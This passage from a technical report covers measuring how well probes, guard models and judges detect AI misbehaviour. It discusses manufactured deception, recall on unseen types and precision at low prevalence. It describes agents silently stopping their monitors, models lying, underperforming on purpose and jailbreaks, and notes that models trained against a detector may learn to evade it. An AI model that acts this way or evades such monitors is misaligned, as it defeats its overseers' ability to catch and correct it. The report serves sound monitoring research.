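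Role-play is easier still, because the prompt tells the model to misbehave or to play a character who would. Recall on role-played cases carries over to real ones only if the detector responds to the behaviour and not to the instruction, which a real agent would not have received. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found probes that detected whether the prompt called for deception, regardless of whether the model went on to deceive successfully.

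Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 1.000 on new instructed examples, but at best 0.918 on incentive examples. A developer who tested such a probe only on instructed deception would therefore have overestimated how well it detects uninstructed deception. Probes trained on incentive examples transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.981 on incentive examples and 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious ones. The study covers only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, whose realism is unconfirmed. Both kinds of example are also manufactured, so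 the gap to real deception could be larger.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to misbehave, producing what they call a model organism. A detector's recall on a model organism carries over to real cases if training produced the behaviour through something like the internal process behind those cases. A model trained to claim that the sky is green, for example, is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, but it may instead have adopted the new belief or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that existing model organisms often fail this test. For most of the seven families it surveyed, it reports only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Their creators had generally checked that the behaviour appeared, but not that the models had a consistent underlying belief.

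Transcripts written by another model are the manufactured positives furthest from real cases. A detector that reads text will perform about as well on real cases as on these transcripts if they imitate the content and style of real cases closely enough. Testing a probe this way requires a stronger assumption. The developer has to run each transcript through the monitored model, so the probe is tested on the activations of a model reading about misconduct, and these must resemble the activations of a model engaging in it.

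This order is only a rough guide, because a carefully written transcript of a silent, subtle act may test a detector better than a hundred replays of a blatant one.

### Whether manufactured deception is deception

A log can show whether an agent stopped its monitor, but labelling behaviour as deceptive requires judging what the model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues have doubts about the existing examples of strategic deception for this reason, and they describe three ways an apparent example can turn out to be something else.

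The behaviour may be a reflex, as it probably is in the model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes to an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone else. To tell which kind of behaviour a model shows, a researcher has to change what its audience seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

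Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the loan decisions. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been planning to conceal information, or just have picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

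The model may also be playing a part. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Novelists who write lying characters are not lying to their readers. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in deployment. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing, and all the models except Gemma rated most groups of them as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written a prompt, AI researcher was a very common answer for MASK and an uncommon one for the real prompts. (Asking the question may itself raise the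 doubt, so this doesn't prove that the model had it while answering the original prompt.)

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. This can make labels wrong if they come from comparing a neutral answer with one given under pressure, as in MASK. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. If the prompt had changed its belief, its claim to be Qwen was sincere. The model dropped the MASK characters much more easily. It almost always went back to identifying as Gemini when told that it could stop role-playing.

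Some wrong answers have a more ordinary explanation than deception. An early version of one lie-detection dataset included a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt stated that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and it required a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to disrupt the plan. It seems to have been trying to refuse within the required format, since a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal that its answer was wrong.

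The hypothetical developer is in a better position because its agents act as well as talk. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a system's own claims as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. But the developer can't tell from the log why an agent stopped its monitor, which matters if it wants a probe that detects concealment rather than carelessness.

### Five workarounds and the replies to them

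Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think all of them are useful and none is enough.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception | Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs confuse these labels too |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Deception without a written plan counts as honesty, and future models may not write their plans down |
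| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers know what the model is supposed to believe | They still have to check that it does, which is harder if they also train it to hide the belief |
| Study misbehaviour in realistic tasks | Actions are better evidence of belief than conversation | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all |
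| Hope that detectors generalise from simple deception | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

More optimistic researchers mostly defend the first workaround. They argue that, for many factual statements, an experimenter can measure whether a model believes them, and that a detector of statements contradicting those beliefs would be valuable whatever the model intended. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, adopted this belief-based definition and tested their methods on a varied set of models that say things they believe to be false. Cooney and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of existing model organisms, so they built 13 better ones and verified the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. This makes the labels more reliable but brings back the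 problem with written reasoning, because a detector could do well on these models by picking up the verbalised belief and still miss a model that writes nothing down.

EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, objects that the definition of a lie leaves out the intention to make somebody believe the statement. Its example is a reply that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow for the sake of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The definition counts this as a lie, though it would mislead nobody. EleutherAI also points out that an agent on a long task can deceive by omission or slanted reporting without making a false claim.

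The optimists are probably right that we can measure whether a model believes a plain fact, so lie detection is reasonable to study now. It would help the hypothetical developer less, because an agent that silently stops its monitor has stated nothing false. A detector of false statements could catch every lie and still miss this behaviour.

### Two false cases among twelve

When positives are few, a couple of wrong labels can change the result substantially. Suppose 2 of the invented developer's 12 positives are false because a clean-up script stopped the monitor by accident. The probe flagged 10 of the 12, so its recall on the 10 genuine positives depends on how many of the false ones it flagged.

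| False cases flagged | Genuine positives flagged | Recall | One-sided 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% |

A developer may be tempted to get the result in the top row by rechecking only its two misses and deciding that they were accidents after all. This would raise its lower bound from 56% to 74% without improving the probe. The developer should instead have all 12 transcripts rechecked, with the same blinding used for grading severity.

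More generally, if a share $e$ of the supposed positives are false cases, and the detector flags a share $f$ of those, then on average

$$\text{measured recall} = (1-e)\,r + e f$$

where $r$ is recall on genuine positives. With real incidents, $f$ may be low, and false cases then make the detector look worse than it is. With manufactured ones the error will often go the other way, because role-play tends to be explicit and easy to flag. If a quarter of the positives are role-play and the detector flags all of them, a true recall of 50% will appear as 62.5%. If all of them are role-play, measured recall is just $f$ and contains no information about $r$. Making more positives by the same method doesn't reduce this error.

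A quarter is a realistic figure. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies using signals such as a changed answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed, and 46% changed for one type of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some answers had probably changed at random, and the original method counted a random change towards the user's opinion as a lie. The reviewed labels may also be wrong, since the agreement rates that Hopkins and colleagues report imply that GPT-5 matched a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples.

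### Recall on types the detector has not seen

Even if every label is correct, a detector may have learned to recognise the method that produced its training examples. Researchers check for this by training the detector on some types of deception and testing it on others.

In an encouraging early result, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) presented simple factual statements to a model as its own replies, each once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A linear probe was trained to identify from the model's activations which instruction had come before. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that this probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on much richer scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a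 test. The probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained a probe by the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 where the prompt told the model to convince a user of something false, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. The last figure, being below 0.5, means the probe usually scored lies lower than honest replies. The activations contained the necessary information, because probes trained on examples from the test datasets had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

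Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. The original wording gave a mean AUC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 wordings for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate of performance in practice.

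Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built the Liars' Bench benchmark to cover a wider range of lies, and found that detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on another, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows their results for a logistic-regression probe on an early layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column gives the AUC of a comparison probe trained on half of the same dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had lied.

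| Subject of the lie | AUC | Recall | AUC, trained on the same type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the model is human or an AI, under instructions to convince the user | 0.76 | 91% | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which the model has instructions to keep secret | 0.40 | 8% | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 96% | 0.75 |
| Whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 1% | 0.94 |

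Mean recall is 49%, which is far from the recall for any of the four types. The 96% also overstates how well the probe works, because Moustafa and colleagues fixed the threshold rather than the false positive rate. With 96% recall and an AUC of only 0.64, the probe must also have flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight families of models, then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the types of lie to say whether they had lied, holding out the other half for testing. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Combining more types in the training data didn't help.

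Detectors transferred only between behaviours that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability also caught models that underperformed at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. This failure came from fine-tuning on a limited set of types. The lies were still detectable, since Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training.

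Prompted models have trouble with unfamiliar types too. In the contest that EleutherAI entered, the organisers' baseline was a language-model judge. It averaged an AUC of 0.96 on one validation set and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other, depending on which model had told the lies. When EleutherAI later ran five of its own probes on a wide range of datasets, each probe scored lies significantly lower than honest replies on at least one dataset.

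EleutherAI also showed that a judge can score well by a shortcut. It built 120 conversations with an identical reply, in which Gemma 3 27B supposedly said it didn't know the answer to a trivia question. Separate trials had established that Gemma could answer half of the questions, so its denials on those were false. Three judge models distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge of the answers to predict whether Gemma could answer. This works for trivia because language models train on much of the same text, but it would not help a judge work out what an agent did recently on a particular machine.

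MOOD covers a wider range of misbehaviour than lying. It trains a guard model on ordinary safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out several known types of failure, then measures recall on those types at a false positive rate of 1%. It also tests adding two anomaly detectors, one that flags text a language model predicts poorly and one that flags activations far from those of safe training conversations. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

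| Type of failure | Guard model | Guard model with anomaly detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe replies like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

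The guard model's published average of 38.8% includes the familiar type in the first row. The mean over the seven unfamiliar types is 31%. A developer who had tested only on the set inspired by the Bing incident would have reported 83%.

The anomaly detectors raised the mean over the seven types to 39%, but the combined monitor also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because they were unfamiliar too. With only the activation-based detector added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Using 20 harmless Swahili examples cut that figure to 7.6%, but this fix works only for kinds of harmless traffic that the developer has already thought of.

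To test more varied training, MOOD trained guard models on six of the seven failure types and tested each model on the seventh. This helped considerably with scheming and hidden use of tools. For most types, though, it caught about as many failures as combining the flags of separate models, each trained on one extra type.

### Testing by type

These results suggest that a developer should hold out whole types of behaviour, just as it would leave out whole incidents when cross-validating. The invented developer might manufacture sessions in which agents kill the monitoring process, edit its configuration, block its network connection, fill the disk so that it crashes, or persuade another agent to turn it off. It would train on four of these methods, test on the fifth, and rotate which one is held out. It should also vary how it produces the positives, so that a probe trained on positives from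 role-play is tested on positives produced by pressure. It must fix the list of types before testing starts, because splitting one type into several would make the evidence look broader than it is.

The developer should report recall on the worst type beside the mean because, as with grades of severity, nobody knows the mix in deployment. The worst type at least shows how badly the detector can fail on something its builders thought of. If the tested types are a random sample of those that could occur, the chance that the next one will do worse than all $k$ of them is

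$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

ignoring ties. With five types this is 17%, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 types. The true chance is probably higher, since developers test the types that are easiest to imagine and produce.

For claims about new types, the sample size is the number of types. The seven unfamiliar sets in MOOD contain 10,235 transcripts, and the guard model caught 29.6% of them. (This differs from the mean of 31% because the sets vary in size.) Treating every transcript as independent gives a 95% interval of 28.7% to 30.5%. The interval for the mean over types uses the standard deviation $s$ of the seven recall figures, which is 31.6 percentage points:

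$$31.3 \pm 2.45 \times \frac{31.6}{\sqrt{7}}$$

This interval runs from 2% to 61%. It is only a rough guide, because the seven figures are far from normally distributed and are not fully independent, since two of the types involve deception about tools. It still gives a much more realistic idea of how the guard model would do on an eighth type, but it covers only the average over many new types. The figure for a single new type could fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.

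The last step is to check whether real positives score like manufactured ones. The developer can run a probe trained on neither and calculate the AUC of real positives against manufactured ones. If the two groups are alike, the AUC should be close to 0.5, and with 12 independent real positives and unlimited manufactured ones it would fall between 0.34 and 0.66 about 95% of the time. A result below 0.34 is therefore good evidence that the manufactured positives are too easy to detect, and the developer should not quote recall on them as an estimate for real cases.

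A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence that real and manufactured positives score alike. If scores are normally distributed, real positives would have to score about 0.85 standard deviations lower than manufactured ones for the developer to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. With a gap that large, a detector that catches 90% of manufactured positives would catch only 67% of real ones. The check is weaker still because the real positives are clustered in four incidents. Even if the two kinds were identical, the average scores of all four incidents would fall below the median manufactured score 1 time in 16 by chance.

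## Applying the estimate to deployment

Once a developer has estimated recall and the false positive rate, it has to work out how many flags in its own traffic are real and how common the behaviour is there. It can't work out either from the test set alone, because it chose the ratio of positives to negatives in that set.

### From recall to precision

If prevalence is $\pi$, a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $\phi$ correctly flags a share $\pi r$ of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)\phi$. Precision is therefore

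$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

The same formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{\phi}$$

For the invented probe, $r/\phi$ is 0.833/0.001, so a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is positive by 833. In the log, where 24 transcripts in a million are positives, the odds rise from 0.000024 to 0.02 and precision is 2%. With the same probe on a test set that has one positive for every four negatives, the odds rise from 0.25 to 208 and precision is 99.5%.

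Better recall would hardly improve precision in the log, since even a probe that caught every positive would have a precision of only 2.3%. Reaching 50% precision at the current recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.002%. To demonstrate the lower rate, the developer would need about 150,000 negatives, none of them flagged.

Whether 2% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If people read the flagged transcripts, they spend about four hours to find each real case, which may be acceptable for a dangerous behaviour. If a flag automatically shuts the agent down, 49 of every 50 shutdowns are mistakes.

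A second detector can raise precision with little extra compute. Suppose the developer loosens the probe's threshold until it flags 1% of negatives and 22 of the 24 positives, then has a language-model reader check the 10,000 or so flagged transcripts. If the reader keeps 90% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, about 120 transcripts remain, 20 of them positives. Precision is then 17%, with about the same recall as before. The developer has to measure the reader's error rates on transcripts that the probe flags, because those negatives are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones.

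Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade for Gemini. The probe classifies the prompts it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Such a cascade misses any positive that the probe scores very low, because the second detector never receives it.

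### A test set with one positive to four negatives

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the one-to-four ratio to test detectors of emotional overreliance on companion chatbots. They prompted language models to detect 14 behaviours in users' messages. These behaviours are not AI misbehaviour, but positives for some of them are very scarce. They tested each detector on all of its positives and four times as many negatives, and repeated this with five separate sets of negatives. Half of the negatives in each set showed one of the other behaviours.

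They fixed the ratio so that scores for common and rare behaviours would be comparable. Otherwise, behaviours with more positives would have looked easier to detect. They warn that their precision and F1 figures apply only to this mix and do not estimate precision at natural prevalence, though the figures can still show which behaviours are harder to detect under the same conditions.

The difference between precision on the test set and precision in deployment is large for rare behaviours. Users made exclusivity claims, which treat the chatbot as the only one who can meet their needs, in 16 of 12,726 messages. The best detector of these claims had an F1 of 0.957 on the test set. If its precision and recall were both 95.7%, it flagged about 1.1% of the test negatives, and the same error rates at natural prevalence would give a precision of 10%.

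Even that figure is rough, because hard negatives (messages that show another of the behaviours) make up half of the test negatives but only about a tenth of the full data. Precision in the full data would be 37% if all the false positives came from those messages and 6% if none did.

Even a detector with a perfect score may have low precision in the full data. One detector of users saying that the chatbot made them feel less alone had an F1 of 1.000 on 7 positives and 140 negatives across the five sets. It had no false positives, so the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 2.1%. At that rate, its precision in the full data would be 2.5%, even with perfect recall.

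### From flags to a rate

The developer can also work in the other direction and use the flags to estimate how common the behaviour is. The share of transcripts that are both flagged and positive equals the flagged share $a$ times precision, and it also equals prevalence times recall. Therefore

$$\pi = a \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In the invented log of one million transcripts, the probe flagged 1,000 (0.1%). Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirmed 20 positives, a precision of 2%. Dividing 20 by the probe's recall of 83% gives an estimate of about 24 positives per million transcripts. The 20 confirmed positives are a complete count of what the probe caught, so the uncertainty about this log comes from recall.

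| Evidence about recall | Recall | Positives per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate, 10 of 12 transcripts | 83% | 24 |
| 95% interval, counting transcripts | 52% to 98% | 20 to 39 |
| 95% interval, counting incidents (3 of 4) | 19% to 99% | 20 to 103 |
| Random audit of 2,000 unflagged transcripts | at least 1.3% | up to about 1,520 |

The figure of 103 is cautious because it counts the fourth incident as a complete miss, although the probe flagged one of its three transcripts. But the first three rows depend on the assumption that positives in the log resemble the 12 the developer already had. The audit doesn't need that assumption, and without it the data are consistent with a rate 60 times the point estimate.

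A forecast for the next million transcripts is even less certain, because the count of 20 is partly due to chance. If positives occur independently, 20 is consistent with a long-run average from 12 to 31. Combining this with the transcript-level interval for recall gives about 12 to 60 per million. Clustering would widen the range, since one large incident could double the count.

Changes in the rate are easier to estimate than the rate itself. If recall stays the same from month to month, it cancels out when the developer divides one month's confirmed positives by another's. Again assuming independence, a rise from 20 to 40 confirmed positives in equal traffic would be significant at the 5% level ($p \approx 0.01$), but a rise from 20 to 30 would not ($p = 0.2$).

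### Reusing precision from another population

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same identity to estimate how often users would jailbreak a chatbot, meaning get it to produce content it should refuse. They ran an automated attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 turns per request. A response counted as a jailbreak if Llama Guard 3 gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. They scored responses with a simple projection of Llama Guard's activations, estimated how often the score would pass a threshold, and multiplied that rate by precision divided by recall. To make jailbreaks rare, they assumed that only a small share of users were attackers and scaled the rate down to match.

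Samples that pass the threshold may themselves be too rare to count directly, so the method estimates their probability in stages. It finds the score that the top 10% of samples exceed, generates new samples above that score, finds the top 10% of those, and repeats until it reaches the threshold. Five such stages reach a probability of 1 in 100,000.

When at least one in 1,000 users was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates are uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be considerably larger.

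The identity gives the right answer only if precision and recall are correct for the population in question. Wang and colleagues measured both once on labelled data and assumed they stay constant. Recall may plausibly do so if the mix of positives doesn't change, but precision falls as attackers become rarer, unless the detector almost never flags harmless traffic. According to their own error analysis, if 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, the estimate is twice as high as it should be even when the detector flags harmless users at a thousandth of the rate at which it flags attackers.

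The invented developer would do much worse if it took its precision from the one-to-four test set:

$$0.001 \times \frac{0.995}{0.833} \approx 1{,}190 \text{ per million}$$

This is 50 times the correct figure. The developer can avoid the error by measuring precision on the flagged transcripts from the log itself, or on a random sample of them if it can't read them all.

The ratio of precision to recall also changed with the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues reused their original ratio on a different style of jailbreak, with one attacker per 1,000 users, the estimates were 58% to 62% of the target. Recalculating the ratio from labelled examples of the new style brought the estimates within 4% of the target. A developer facing a new kind of incident would rarely have enough labelled positives to recalculate the ratio.

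Under certain assumptions about the sampling, the method's estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true probability. This formal guarantee limits only overestimates, whereas someone worried about a dangerous behaviour needs a limit on underestimates.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

The flag-based estimate requires some confirmed positives. A developer that has found none, or wants a rate before release, can try to make the behaviour more common in a controlled way and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If a modified model $q$ produces transcript $y_i$ with probability $q(y_i)$ and the original model does so with probability $p(y_i)$, the estimated rate of the behaviour from $n$ transcripts of the modified model is

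$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{positives}} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

A positive that the modified model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a case.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it would write text that is very hard to read by a standard readability score. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme scores. They ran it with several strengths of bias towards those scores and combined the samples, weighting each to recover the original distribution.

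The researchers also drew 4.2 million stories by ordinary sampling, using about as many tokens as the biased sampling did. Few or none of these stories had the most extreme scores, while the biased samples covered that range and gave estimates for outcomes orders of magnitude rarer. But some of those estimates changed by nearly their full value when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they trust only the order of magnitude.

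The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, because a yes-or-no result doesn't let the sampler distinguish near misses from other negatives. Even a gradual score can favour the wrong outputs. Many of the stories that the readability score rated hardest to read were nonsense in which the model repeated a syllable dozens of times, rather than sophisticated prose. The invented developer could guide the search with its probe's score but, as in the log audit, would find few of the positives that the probe misses.

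Xun and colleagues tested the accuracy of importance sampling on behaviours whose true rates are known. Their PosteriorBench has 21 tasks on a small language model. The behaviours include profanity and mentioning goblins, and their rates range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They made each behaviour more common by writing a system prompt, adding a vector to the model's activations, or training the model on examples. They then estimated the behaviour's original rate from 960 responses.

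Ordinary fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour was the most accurate method. At its largest budget, it was off by a factor of about four on average, and mixing in the original model's predictions reduced this to a little over three. The best prompt-based methods were off by factors of about 20 to 90.

Simple counting does better than this if the developer can sample enough responses. Fine-tuning needed about a million model runs just to match the prompt-based methods. In a million ordinary responses, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 10 times, which gives a standard error of 32% of the estimated rate. The methods that need fewer runs are therefore most useful when the developer can't sample enough responses for counting to find any cases, and a very rough figure is better than none.

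Their errors also tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Suppose half of a model's misbehaviour takes a form that the modified model produces only once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 960 will almost certainly miss that form, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. Very occasionally a sample will include it, with a very large weight, so the estimate is correct on average but usually too low. In Xun and colleagues' results, samplers that needed fewer than 960 responses for an accurate estimate had a median error of about 7%, while the others mostly underestimated the rate.

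The estimate needs roughly $e^{D}/h$ responses, where $h$ is the fraction of the modified model's responses that show the behaviour and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the modified model's examples cover the original model's. If the modified model shows the behaviour half the time, a $D$ of 5 requires about 300 responses and a $D$ of 15 requires 6.5 million. $D$ adds up over the tokens of a response. The benchmark's responses had at most 50 tokens, so the estimate would probably be far harder to make for an agent's session of several hundred steps.

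These estimates mostly concern one prompt at a time, but a deployed model receives millions of different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to elicit a behaviour, then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts. Dorman and colleagues report that this worked for Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and suggest combining it with their own method.

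A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the extrapolation matters. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 10 has a probability above 1 in a billion of eliciting the behaviour, 1 in 100 has a probability above 1 in 10 million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 100,000. Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability threshold rises a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, 1 prompt in 100,000 will elicit the behaviour more than 10% of the time. That prompt adds about 1 in a million to the average rate, while the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 adds only about 1 in 100 million. Nearly all the risk would come from prompts that the test was too small to include.

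The forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data and on the test prompts being a fair sample of deployment prompts. A new kind of task could break both assumptions. Like the other methods, this one needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. If the hypothetical developer used its probe to do this, it would be forecasting how often the probe flags a response rather than how often the behaviour occurs.

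### When a validation expires

A measured recall applies only to the detector, monitored model and kind of traffic used to measure it, and may no longer be accurate if any of these changes.

Updating the monitored model affects a probe most directly, because the probe's weights were fitted to that model's activations. A language-model reader will still run on the new model's transcripts, but its recall may change if they contain less explanation of the model's actions. Retraining a probe can change its performance even if the training data stay the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, particularly non-linear ones, varied a lot with the random seed used in training, so the old probe's results can't be assumed to hold for a retrained one.

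New tasks can change both error rates, but the developer will usually notice only a change in false positives. If the false positive rate doubles, flags in a million transcripts rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000. If recall instead falls from 83% to 40%, flags fall from about 1,000 to about 990, which is well within normal variation. Confirmed positives would fall from 20 to about 10, but this could also mean that the agents were behaving better.

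After a modest change, the developer can still use old results by counting each old positive as a fraction of a new one. With a weight of one half, 10 out of 12 becomes 5 out of 6, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior widens from 55–95% to 42–96%. The weight is a judgement about how similar the old and new conditions are, so the developer should choose it before looking at any new positives. After a complete change of model, the developer might give a probe's old results a weight close to zero.

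Using the detector's output in training is the most serious change, because the detector then influences the behaviour it is meant to measure. For example, a model trained against a lie detector may learn to lie less, or to lie in ways the detector misses. Suppose the invented developer penalises its agents for every flag, and confirmed positives fall from 20 per million to 2. The behaviour may have become ten times rarer, or it may be as common as before and the probe's recall may have fallen to 8%. The probe's flags look the same in both cases, and a random audit of 2,000 transcripts would almost certainly find nothing in either.

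The developer can reduce this problem by keeping a second detector out of training and comparing its results with the probe's. If the probe's confirmed positives fall by 90% and the second detector's fall by only 20%, the agents have probably learned to avoid the probe. The second detector must also stay out of informal decisions. If the developer repeatedly chooses the model version with the fewest flags, it favours versions whose dangerous behaviour the detector misses, even though no training run uses the score.

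Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adjust their prompts to evade the defences. Recall on a fixed set of past attacks is therefore a poor estimate of recall against attackers who can keep trying.

### What developers report

Kramár and colleagues' paper on the Gemini probes is a useful example of how to report recall by type. They define separate error rates for nine kinds of prompt, and list which kinds they used to train the probes and which they used to choose thresholds.

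| Kind of prompt in the test | Used in training | Used to choose the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, unrelated to cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless but similar to attacks, short | Yes | No |
| Harmless but similar to attacks, multi-turn | Yes | No |
| Random traffic with long prompts | No | No |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | No | No |
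| Existing jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming | No | No |

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Three of the five kinds of attack are also absent from training, so the results include recall on kinds the detector wasn't trained on. The results also give a separate error rate for long prompts, so readers concerned about those don't have to rely on an average.

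The paper's overall error rate is a weighted combination of false positive and false negative rates, with false positives on unrelated harmless prompts weighted most heavily. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold when most users are harmless, but it isn't the share of prompts that a deployed probe gets wrong. That share depends on how common each kind of prompt is. The paper also says that its findings informed the probes in Gemini, but this doesn't establish that the deployed probes have the same error rates.

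An outsider cannot calculate a detector's precision in deployment or the rate of the behaviour from test-set error rates alone, however detailed. The developer also has to publish how many transcripts the detector processed in a given period, how many it flagged, how many flagged transcripts human reviewers checked, how they chose them, and how many they confirmed. The developer may have a good reason to withhold some figures, since recall by type could show attackers which approach works best. It could still publish the overall figures and give the full set to an outside evaluator.

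Evaluators should report where the positives came from as well as how many there are. Nguyen and colleagues list both the messages and the conversations in which each behaviour occurred. Their detector of distress about attachment to the chatbot had an F1 of 0.955, but its 27 positives came from only two conversations. They say this is limited evidence about other users.

The invented developer could report that the probe flagged 10 of 12 transcripts, that the 12 came from four incidents staff happened to notice, and that both misses came from the same incident. Reporting only "83% recall" would leave out most of what a reader needs. The developer should also state which version of the model it tested, when, and whether anyone has since used the probe's flags in training.
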